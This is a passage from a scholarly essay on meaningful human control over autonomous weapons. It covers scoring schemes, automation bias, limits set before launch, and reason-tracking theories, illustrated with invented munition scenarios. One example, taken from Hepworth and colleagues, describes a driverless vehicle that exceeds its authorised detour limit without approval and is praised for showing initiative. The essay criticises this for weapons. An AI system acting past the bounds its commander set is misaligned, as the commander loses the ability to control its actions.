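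The approach also requires states to accept a strict default before they negotiate exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that some major military powers, including the United States, have resisted such a binding rule.

### Can strength in one element make up for weakness in another?

If control comes in degrees, perhaps someone can measure it. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score for software weapons that select their own targets. They mark each weapon from 0 to 1 on five aspects and take a weighted average:

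Score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Understanding is how thoroughly the state studied the weapon's behaviour before using it. Prediction is whether the state can list the targets in advance, and override is whether an operator can abort at any moment. Time is the interval between noticing an action and losing the chance to undo it. Audit is whether people outside the unit can review a record of what the weapon did. Nayak and colleagues describe their weights as illustrative. They give override the most weight because European AI law and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat the ability to stop a system as a main dividing line.

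The trouble with an average is that a high mark can hide a low one. A weapon whose behaviour nobody has studied gets 0 for understanding. With full marks for everything else it still scores 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.75. Whether 0.75 is a pass depends on the targets, because the threshold rises with the risk of hitting civilians:

Threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15. If π is 0.85, the threshold is 0.875 and the unstudied weapon fails. If π is 0.67, the threshold is just under 0.75 and the weapon passes, even though one of its targets is probably civilian.

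Time is an even more awkward case for a standard based on stopping attacks. Suppose a weapon gets full marks on everything except time, where it gets 0. Its operator has an abort button that always works, but by the time she sees an attack, it is too late to undo it. The weapon still scores 0.90, above the threshold of 0.875. The operator with 15 seconds would also do badly on time, since full marks require hours, but this could lower her weapon's score by at most 0.10.

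Nayak and colleagues are aware of the problem. In their own example, a weapon that scores 0.60 for override and full marks on everything else gets a total of 0.88, which is also a pass. They therefore add a minimum for each aspect. With π at 0.85, these minimums are about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for each of the others. This is the right repair, but it makes the total almost redundant, because any weapon that meets all the minimums also reaches the threshold.

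One element of control can make up for another only within limits. An operator may cope with a confusing display if she has longer to study it. But extra time does not help her if she cannot stop the attack, and neither does a thorough knowledge of the weapon if the attack is over before she can react.

The score may still be useful for comparing weapons. Nayak and colleagues applied it to eleven cyber operations that investigators have attributed to states, and all scored between 0.19 and 0.66. Stuxnet, a program that targeted Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges, scored 0.44. An imaginary defensive system with good safeguards scored 0.91. Three separate runs of a language model scored the same cases from the written criteria. They gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold at π = 0.85, and scored every real operation lower than Nayak and colleagues had. The low scores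 of the real weapons therefore seem better supported than the claim that any weapon could pass.

### Approval in name only

The main objection to relying on human approval is that the approval can be nominal. A military force could say it had a human in the loop when the machine made the decisions in practice.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Noel Sharkey cites a study by M. L. Cummings of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight and assigning them to targets. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations (level 3) were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. This evidence is directly relevant because the reason for having a person approve recommendations is to catch the wrong ones.

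A larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), found a more complicated pattern. It was a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults did an identification task, in nine countries whose AI industries differ in size. Some participants had help from a human and some from an AI, described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI, then levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the helper's competence also made a difference.

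The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were ordinary adults, and trained operators might do better or worse with lives at stake. The results do show that a person checking a machine can trust it too much or too little. The munition's operator might let it attack a tractor, or abort an attack on a real tank. Noel Sharkey cites the Patriot accidents as an example of what happens when people have to veto quickly. They fit his argument, but two accidents are too few to separate the effect of time pressure from that of faulty software or poor training.

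An operator who approves nearly every target may still be reviewing each one carefully. If the software is right about 98 targets in 100, a careful operator approves 98 and a careless one approves all 100. Their approval rates are almost the same, but the careful operator has prevented two wrongful attacks. To tell them apart, a force should test how operators respond when the software is wrong. It could plant false targets in exercises, much as Cummings compared people's performance when the recommendations were bad.

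### Training, better displays and more time

People who defend human approval reply that these are failings of particular systems and that militaries can correct them. Amoroso and Tamburrini want training that teaches operators where a weapon is known or likely to go wrong, so that they stay critical of it. But Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with a little knowledge are the most prone to automation bias, so a short course might make operators confident in the software before they are able to question it. This is conjecture, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

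Amoroso and Tamburrini also want displays that show, in a form people can understand, what the machine has sensed and why it proposes a target. In 2019 they conceded that systems built on deep neural networks mostly could not provide this, and concluded that weapons without it cannot be under meaningful control. Even a clear explanation can mislead, because software that has mistaken a tractor for a tank may explain persuasively why the vehicle looks like a tank. The operator would be better off with information the software has not interpreted, such as live video of the vehicle.

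Neither reply helps much if the operator has only 15 seconds. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says designers of military human-machine teams should create conditions that include sufficient time, information and awareness of the situation. The simplest improvement to the munition would be to drop the deadline and have it attack only after the operator approves. Some targets would escape while she was deciding. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the slower pace as an advantage because it keeps attacks from becoming too fast for people to follow. A force could also punish operators for approving the wrong targets, which might make them more attentive but would not give them more time to look.

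In missile defence, operators often cannot be given more time to decide. If a missile will hit the ship in a few seconds, making the gun wait for approval may get the crew killed, and a veto is of little use to someone who cannot identify what is approaching in that time. Most of the crew's control then lies in deciding when to put the gun in automatic mode and when to switch it off because friendly aircraft are near.

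## Can limits set before launch amount to control?

A ship's crew that cannot judge each incoming missile still decides when to put the gun in automatic mode. Some writers think most control over weapons works this way. In their view, people largely settle what a weapon will hit before any operator looks at a screen, when they design and test it, plan its mission, and limit what it may attack, where and for how long. If they are right, even a weapon that nobody can recall could be under meaningful human control, provided someone restricted it well enough before launch.

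### Decisions made before anyone sees the target

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in artificial intelligence and international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute with an imagined strike. A drone detects a vehicle carrying enemy forces in a remote area, predicts that it will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and prompts its operator to approve an attack. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone attacks with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

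Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers built the system, and a campaign planner allowed it to strike in remote areas. Somebody also made it possible for the drone to fire without an answer, and had more than 15 seconds to consider that choice. She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical use. The most critical planning decision, in her view, is whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment. Design also affects what the operator can do later. Operators may respond differently to a screen that reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to one that emphasises the 5% probability that it is not. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator "a latecomer", who can influence the weapon only if its design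 allows it.

Merel Ekelhof bases a related argument on how armed forces organise attacks. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, compared the rival definitions of meaningful human control and found that they mostly agree, but that discussions of them keep "a narrow focus". In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complained that nobody knows what the phrase means in practice and looked at how armed forces choose and attack targets. They do so in a cycle of many steps, with different people exercising some control at different points. Ekelhof concludes from this practice that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

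Before the operator of the armoured-vehicle munition sat down, intelligence officers would have reported the tanks, a planner would have drawn the 10 km square, and a lawyer might have reviewed the plan. Anyone who looked only at her 15 seconds would miss most of the decisions that determine what the munition hits. But a description of how armies work does not show that they work well enough, because a long chain of approvals can also pass a mistake along.

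### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, worked out what such limits might be, in a project that SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, ran with the International Committee of the Red Cross. They start from the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, when and where, and propose three kinds of measure to reduce it or compensate for it:

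| Control over | Typical measures | Applied to the armoured-vehicle munition |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Limits on target type, area, duration and size of effects; automatic shutdown | It attacks only tanks, and destroys itself if it leaves the square |
| The surroundings | Exclusion zones, barriers, warnings | Troops close the roads through the square and warn farmers |
| Supervision | Displays, training, means of intervening | The operator has a screen and an abort button |

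A limit on target type is most reliable for objects that are military by nature and will stay so, such as warships or incoming missiles. But a bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it brings a military advantage, and this can change while the weapon is searching. Armed forces already control the surroundings of some weapons, including sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air-defence systems.

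Each kind of control can partly compensate for weakness in another. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for instance, supervision may fail, so the limits built into the weapon have to be stricter. Supervision may also take more people than one would expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee unmanned vehicles safely:

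People = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

For one munition with one warhead this gives three people, where the invented case has a single operator.

Boulanin and colleagues do not think limits set before launch are usually enough, and in most foreseeable cases they want all three kinds of control. They would allow a weapon to operate without supervision only in some narrow circumstances, when it attacks objects and the other controls make the user sufficiently certain that it will not endanger civilians. They argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace judgment about the specific attack.

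They also hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers everything in its area that fits the target description. On this view, the commander must make the legal judgment at launch, as people who stress early control would like. But that judgment is also harder, because it must hold for every part of the square for the next hour.

### What a smaller box achieves

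A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much limits on area and time can reduce mistaken attacks. Suppose that 0.02 civilian vehicles that could be confused with tanks appear per square kilometre per hour, and that the munition misidentifies and attacks 5% of them.

Expected wrongful attacks = vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate

- 100 km² for an hour: 0.02 × 100 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1
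- 4 km² for 10 minutes: 0.02 × 4 × 1/6 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0007

The wide search leads to one wrongful attack in every 10 launches on average, and the narrow search to one in about 1,500. With the same software, the commander has made the risk 150 times smaller by cutting the area by a factor of 25 and the duration by a factor of six.

However, the risk falls only because the munition searches less. To search the whole 100 km² for an hour in these small portions, the commander would need 150 launches, and the expected number of wrongful attacks would again be 0.1. The limit therefore helps him only if he has good reason to believe that the tanks are in the 4 km² he chooses.

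The figure also has other gaps. It gives hitting a full bus the same weight as hitting a tractor with one driver. It excludes bystanders whom the munition kills when it correctly attacks a tank, and soldiers who are trying to surrender. It is based on vehicles arriving one by one at a steady rate, although farmers may bring out several machines at harvest, and software that mistakes one combine harvester for a tank will probably mistake others of the same model. The 5% may come from tests in very different terrain. Finally, low risk is not the same as control, since a munition wandering at random over an empty ocean would pose an even lower risk.

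### Wood's case for weapons that nobody supervises

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (2026, published online November 2025) that limits like these can amount to meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene after launch. He first objects to standards that he regards as disguised bans. If control requires a person to take part in every attack, no off-the-loop weapon can meet the standard, however carefully someone uses it. The same standard would prohibit some missile defences that hardly anyone objects to, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

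The word "disguise" is not always fair, since Wood himself quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that only a ban can guarantee such control. The objection shows that a standard of this kind doesn't help anyone tell acceptable uses of off-the-loop weapons from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't show that a ban would be wrong.

Wood argues that control has never depended on watching a weapon until it strikes. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines, fire long-range artillery and launch missiles that need no further guidance, and they can do so lawfully if they take proper precautions. More distance in time or space calls for more precautions, but in his view distance alone does not remove control.

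Precautions can tie the weapon's behaviour to a human decision. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city 50 miles away. Other limits concern place and time. A weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers may be acceptable far from any construction site, and one that confuses them with farm machinery may be acceptable at night, when farmers are at home. The commander can also narrow the target description by requiring a match on radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors before an attack, though he might switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground muffles a tank. He can also load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not strike.

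Every limit set before launch reduces the number of things the weapon might do. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which someone sets the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people must be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop. An essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly describes human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war, rather than physical control of a weapon.

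In Wood's main example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. He therefore meant to destroy every armoured vehicle the weapon attacks there. Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system. It still counts as one if it hits a bulldozer by mistake, as long as the combatant knew the risk and took precautions. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters controls the grenade in the same sense, even though civilians may be inside. The user must be competent, meaning he knows the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and to restrict it.

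A "will-offloading" system, by contrast, replaces the user's decision. Wood's example is software that recommends targets. If an officer defers to it, she has stopped deciding, even though she approves every strike. An off-the-loop weapon may therefore be under better control than one with a human in the loop.

This is a good argument against relying on operators who approve whatever the screen suggests. But whether a system offloads the will depends on how people use it as well as on what it is, and Wood accepts that decision-support software need not do so. A commander also offloads his will if planning software proposes the square, the hour and the target type and he accepts all three without thinking. He is then no more making a decision when he launches than the officer is when he clicks.

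Wood also sometimes sets a very low bar for control. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon and is using it negligently. This explains why we blame the shooter, but it allows a weapon to be under meaningful control when its user has no idea whom it will hit, which the standard was meant to rule out. His requirement of competence is better, because the user must be able to reasonably foresee the outcome. A commander who has watched the 4 km² for days could meet it, but one who sends the munition over 100 km² of unfamiliar farmland probably could not.

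### Signing a directive, or stating an intention

Wood does not say how a force would show that a commander had thought the attack through. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests a signed "advance control directive", modelled on the medical documents in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Because weapons may act faster than people can think, the commander would rehearse beforehand in simulation, slowing down systems that react too quickly to follow and speeding up those that do almost nothing for long periods. The directive would then describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions for using it, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for which functions. As in medicine, the person signing must be well informed, capable of the task, and free from coercion.

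Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, acknowledges the model's weakness. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that medical directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in unforeseen ways. Military plans have the same problem. At Goose Green in the Falklands War, she notes, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She replies that machines, unlike people, cannot change their minds about the agreement, and that armed forces can restrict them to functions for which planning works. This addresses changes in the machine but not in the place where it is used. The directive's main benefit may be that investigators can later compare what the commander knew and authorised with what happened.

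Devitt offers the directive as a way to keep people responsible, without claiming to settle what meaningful control is. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further and want to replace the word "control" with "command". They argue that control implies close supervision, which gives up the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy disrupts communications. They would give machines orders on the model of mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how.

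Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to notify him and recommend a course of action if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a report, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when he finally receives the news. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative expected from a good human subordinate.

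That may be sensible for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A munition doing the same would cross the edge of its square because the tanks had driven out and it could not reach the commander, whose estimate of the risk covers only the square. If the limit gives way when the link fails, no control is left. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that giving machines initiative within firm bounds is a challenge for engineers and institutions. Until someone solves it, Wood's fixed limits and Devitt's authorised actions are a safer basis for weapons than a statement of intent.

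### When the facts change after launch

Fixed limits have their own weakness, because conditions can change after launch. Suppose that families fleeing the fighting drive their tractors into the 4 km² search area just after launch, and the number of vehicles the weapon could mistake for targets rises from 0.02 to 2 per square kilometre per hour. Although the commander's limits have not changed, the expected number of wrongful attacks in 10 minutes rises to almost 0.07, not far below the figure for the wide search.

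Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. They can, but much more can change in 10 minutes. A better reply is that militaries can use such weapons where change is slow or where troops can prevent it, for example at sea or on land with closed roads, and can keep the search short. Boulanin and colleagues would require supervision in all but the most static and predictable environments. This seems right, because limits set in advance work only while the facts they are based on remain true.

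Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because it depends on who is near the target and on what the attack would gain at that moment. The value of destroying a tank might fall sharply within the hour if its unit begins to retreat. Boulanin and colleagues add that neither the harm nor the advantage is easy to quantify, so a commander cannot simply program the comparison into the weapon. But he can set limits so strict that no attack within them could plausibly cause excessive harm. If he sends the munition over a desert valley that he has observed for days, he can judge the worst case once, before launch. Over a town, the worst case might be a school bus beside a tank, and limits strict enough to rule that out would also rule out most attacks. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful is also hard to meet in advance, because nobody can cancel an off-the-loop attack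 once it is launched. The commander must therefore be confident before launch that no cancellation will be needed.

Some experts call weapons "unpredictable by design" if their software keeps learning and changing how they choose targets after activation. Wood excludes such weapons from his argument, as he must, because if the targeting rules change in flight, the commander's decision no longer determines what the weapon attacks.

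Software that learned before launch and then stays fixed is a less clear case. Its makers may not be able to explain why it selects a target, and they cannot test it in every situation. Wood says this kind of unpredictability may make the weapon unlawful, since the user cannot limit its effects, but does not mean that the user lacks control. The distinction hardly matters to a commander deciding whether to launch. He needs a narrower target description and tests in similar terrain, and without them he should choose another weapon.

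### Control that belongs to no one in particular

If control lies in many earlier decisions, it may be hard to find a person who has it. Imagine that engineers measured the 5% error rate in a desert, analysts counted vehicles in winter, and a planner drew the square over farmland at harvest time. The commander approved the plan. Each did a competent job, but nobody noticed that the error rate and the vehicle count came from conditions unlike those in the square.

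Trabucco treats the involvement of many people as an opportunity, because each stage offers another chance to build in human judgment. But she does not claim that the stages together add up to meaningful control. Boulanin and colleagues warn that dividing roles among several users can dilute control. Hepworth and colleagues would ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit, using rules and habits that armed forces already have. Such accountability might help an inquiry after the attack, but it would not by itself have led anyone to compare the desert tests with the harvest.

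Devitt's directive comes closer to solving this. She expects the commander who signs it to know the system intimately, and more senior leaders to understand at least its main decision points and limits. In this case, the signer would have to ask where the engineers measured the error rate and in which month the analysts counted vehicles. Other people can supply the figures and draw the square, but at least one person must understand how they fit together and have the authority to refuse the launch.

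## Is a weapon under control if it responds to the right human reasons?

Limits set before launch are safe only if at least one person understands how the weapon, the plan and the surroundings fit together. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out an influential philosophical theory with a similar requirement. They also argue that a weapon is under control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason to hold fire when an enemy surrenders. By this test, being able to call off a weapon is neither sufficient nor necessary for controlling it.

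### Guidance control

The theory comes from work on moral responsibility. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This depends on the mechanism behind the action, which in ordinary life is the person's own process of deciding. There are two conditions:

1. The mechanism responds to reasons. When there are strong reasons to act differently, it can recognise them and lead the person to act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances.
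2. The mechanism is the person's own. She has taken responsibility for it, because she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that he ought to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to leave the house. He fails the first condition because he cannot act on a reason he recognises. Drugs and brain injuries can have the same effect, and Fischer and Ravizza's list of excuses also includes coercive threats. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but she fails the second condition because those reasons are someone else's.

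Neither condition requires a person to respond well every time. People with good judgment sometimes forget things and do wrong, and we blame them because they could have done better.

A person can also use something outside her head to make a decision. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act.

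### Tracking and tracing

They turn Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into two conditions on weapons, which they call tracking and tracing. Neither word has its usual military meaning here.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Suppose a television viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the channel shows last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees Federer about to win, and turns off the television. He later wins the real match too. Her belief that he is champion is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

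A weapon's behaviour has to vary in a similar way. If there are children at the target, the system should detect them, and if there are none, it should not report any. It should also act differently when the people behind it have different reasons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with robot swarms in emergencies, calls the first requirement world-tracking and the second reason-tracking, which includes responding to people's changing instructions.

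Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a munition could pass every test in the desert because it had learned to recognise tyre marks in sand rather than the vehicles that made them.

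Stated in full, the conditions are:

- **Tracking:** the system must be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

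### A surrender the munition cannot see

Suppose the armoured-vehicle munition is overhead when a tank stops and its crew climb out waving a white flag. The software recognises the tank by its shape and heat, and puts a symbol on the operator's screen. She has 15 seconds to abort, sees nothing to worry her, and lets the attack proceed.

The munition attacked after the crew surrendered, just as it would have if they had not. Its behaviour therefore does not track surrender, which here makes the difference between a lawful attack and an unlawful one. The operator's abort button worked throughout, but this does not help, because nothing on the screen gave her a reason to press it.

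Live video could correct this. The munition still could not recognise a surrender, but the operator could, and together they would track it if 15 seconds gave her enough time to notice the flag and react. Alternatively, engineers could design the software to recognise white flags and hold fire when it detected one. It would have to do both, since a munition that detected the flag and attacked anyway would not be tracking the reason to hold fire.

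Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable the response must be, but they do not say what it should be. If the munition holds fire in 19 surrenders out of 20, their theory alone does not settle whether it is under control. One could require it to do at least as well as soldiers, as Heller does for compliance with the law, but that standard would depend on how often soldiers make mistakes, which is disputed.

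### An operator nobody trained

Now suppose the operator has live video but moved to this job from another one that morning. Nobody has told her that the software confuses tractors with tanks.

Her ignorance can affect tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew who know about the error can still work out the fuel level, but a new crew cannot. In the same way, a trained operator might check every suggested target for signs of a tractor, while the new operator trusts the label.

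The tracing condition does not require the operator to understand the munition, as long as somebody relevant does. It could be met if the commander knows the munition's weaknesses, knows that the operator is new, and has limited the search so that her mistakes can do little harm. It is more likely to fail if he relies on her to catch errors.

The tracing condition can also fail when several people each meet only part of it. Programmers may know the machine's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because commanders decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the condition in this case, because the same person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. This explains what went wrong in the harvest-time launch, where nobody had put the specialists' findings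 together.

Making commanders responsible by regulation does not give them the understanding they lack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained. Many commanders would struggle to assess all of this, even if ordered to.

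The usual example of tracing in moral philosophy is a drunk driver. She may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. Similarly, an officer who puts an untrained operator at the console may be responsible for what follows. But the example shows only that somebody is to blame, since nobody was in control of the car when it crashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing is also meant to prevent harm, because it requires people who are able and motivated to act beforehand. This makes tracing a better condition for control, provided those people gain their understanding before the launch rather than in the inquiry afterwards.

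### Control with nobody watching

In a third case, there is no operator and no radio link. The commander has watched a desert valley for days, and his troops have closed the roads into it. He knows that the enemy will send remotely driven armoured vehicles through that night. He launches the munition to operate for ten minutes, with a target description that engineers have tested in similar terrain. He understands how it can fail, and he knows that others will hold him responsible for what it does.

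The munition still cannot recognise a surrender, but the vehicles have no crews to surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. For example, a city could build separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The commander has closed the roads and chosen a target with nobody on board, which removes most of the situations the munition would handle badly.

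Under their theory, this munition can therefore count as under control, while the one that attacked the surrendering crew does not, even though only that one had an operator. In their view, control does not require a person to be near the attack in time or space. But they agree with critics that current systems which start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They also reject the suggestion that commanders need only follow existing NATO targeting procedures, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon.

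A mission can also go well without being under control. Suppose that nobody closed the roads, but local families happened to stay at home. The munition destroys only military vehicles, but it would have attacked a tractor if one had come. By the tracking test, the munition was not under control, and the commander was lucky. If troops block the roads, a tractor becomes unlikely enough to ignore, although the theory doesn't specify exactly how unlikely an event must be, or how reliable a response must be.

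Some reasons can arise only after launch. If the two sides agree a ceasefire three minutes into the search, the commander has a strong reason to stop the weapon but cannot. The tracking condition therefore also favours short searches.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the relevant reasons belong to humans. They leave whose reasons count to be decided case by case, based on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. This leaves a lot open, because an operator, her commander and their government may want different things from the same attack.

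Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, offer a way to arrange these reasons. They study cars that can switch between manual and automated driving, and order reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. A driver's intention to steer right is a near reason. Behind it may be her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home, and her wish to be rested for work. Traffic laws and social norms are more distant still. Reasons for and against an attack by the munition could form a similar scale:

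| Whose reason | Example | Distance from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Abort this attack | Nearest |
| Commander | Stop the column, but leave the bridge intact | Further |
| State | Keep the war from spreading to a neighbouring country | Further still |
| Society | Spare people who surrender | Furthest |

Whether a reason counts as near depends only on its place in the order of reasons, however long the system takes to respond. A vehicle on Mars may take about 14 minutes to respond to a driver on Earth, but the driver's intention to steer it away from a crater is still a near reason.

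A system can respond perfectly to near reasons and fail to respond to distant ones, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses. In 2016, the driver of a Tesla on autopilot was killed when the car drove into a lorry. The car responded to its pedals and steering wheel, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that. Its sensors had not recognised the lorry, and it was not designed to slow down and pull over when he did not respond to its warnings. Similarly, the munition could obey every abort command and still bring down the bridge that the commander needs.

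Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. A car that stopped safely when it noticed its driver was inattentive would act more as he wanted, even though it relied on him less.

They suggest, as an example, that a car should act on a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their story, a tired driver wants to pass an accident without helping. His car takes over, pulls in and tells him to get out and help, because the law requires it. A similar rule for weapons would support the software Smith describes, which blocks fire on hospitals.

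The rule is worrying for operators, however. Suppose an operator wants to spare a half-dressed enemy soldier, as Orwell did, but her commander has ordered the destruction of every lawful target. The weapon would ignore her abort command because her reason is nearer than his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not propose their rule for weapons, and they note that other rules could give individual users more freedom. For weapons, a safer rule would stop an attack if the operator or the commander objected, or if the law prohibited it.

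The scale shows where reasons conflict but not which should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about which should. Roff and Moyes said that the line for "meaningful" control would be a political choice, and much of that choice still has to be made when deciding which reasons are "relevant".

### What people want and what they have reason to do

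Even if everyone agreed that the commander's reasons count, "his reasons" could mean two things. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that move a person to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. Suppose the commander wants to destroy tanks in a village he believes is empty, but families came back during the night. His goal and his belief are his motivating reasons to attack. The families' presence is a strong normative reason not to, even though he doesn't know about it.

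Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which suggests that the munition should follow what the commander intends. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the munition should respond to normative reasons instead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains that, on this view, a system is not under meaningful control if it responds only to the reasons that happen to motivate its user.

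This revision fits the theory of guidance control better. A drug addict's behaviour responds to her craving, which is a motivating reason, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to her good reasons for stopping.

But it also makes it harder to say who is in control. The families' presence is a reason against the attack for the operator, the commander and the programmer alike, so if the munition holds fire because of the families, this does not show that it is responding to one of these people in particular. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are shared in this way. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons, and to use tracing to determine who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that this is a problem for any version of the theory that bases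 responsibility on tracking alone. Separating the two questions is sensible because a weapon can respond to a good reason even if nobody understood how it would behave.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood grants that the theory gives meaningful human control a solid philosophical basis, but objects that the tracking requirement is too strict. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F. The thermostat keeps the room at that temperature, and he clearly controls it. Then a colleague arrives whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous for him. Wood now has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to moral reasons. If control required tracking, he would not control his thermostat.

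Wood also imagines a thermostat that senses how warm he feels and learns to keep him comfortable, in case someone objects that an ordinary one is too simple to compare with an autonomous weapon. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. Wood says that the thermostat is still under his control, even if he can change its settings only early in the morning, and that he just failed to think of his colleague.

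Wood makes the same argument about weapons. International law does not require them to weigh moral reasons, because that is the job of the people who use them. Wood also thinks that if a person firing blindly into the air does not control the gun, then neither does a shooter whose bullet is blown off course by the wind. He thinks the theory confuses having control with using it well.

The best reply is that tracking applies to the person and the device together. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that it concerns "systems-at-large", and that the people in such a system can supply the responsiveness its machines lack. If Wood had remembered his colleague, he would have set the thermostat higher and the room would have been warmer. He and the thermostat were able to respond to the reason, but didn't because he forgot. Fischer and Ravizza require the capacity to respond to reasons, not perfect use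 of it, so the theory agrees with Wood that he was in control and at fault. Wind is not a problem for the theory either, because a shooter who can allow for it has enough control even if some shots miss.

The thermostat that Wood can adjust only in the morning is a harder case. Suppose his colleague calls at noon to announce an unexpected visit. Wood now knows of a reason to change the setting but can't act on it. He controlled the setting that morning, and may have been unwise to rely on such a thermostat, but it is odd to say that he controls the temperature that afternoon. A commander whose munition has no radio link is in the same position when a ceasefire begins after launch. Tracking explains what the commander has lost, while Wood's account has to explain it as a risk the commander accepted earlier.

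A person can control a gun without controlling the attack. Wood concedes that someone who fires into the air does not control exactly where each bullet lands.

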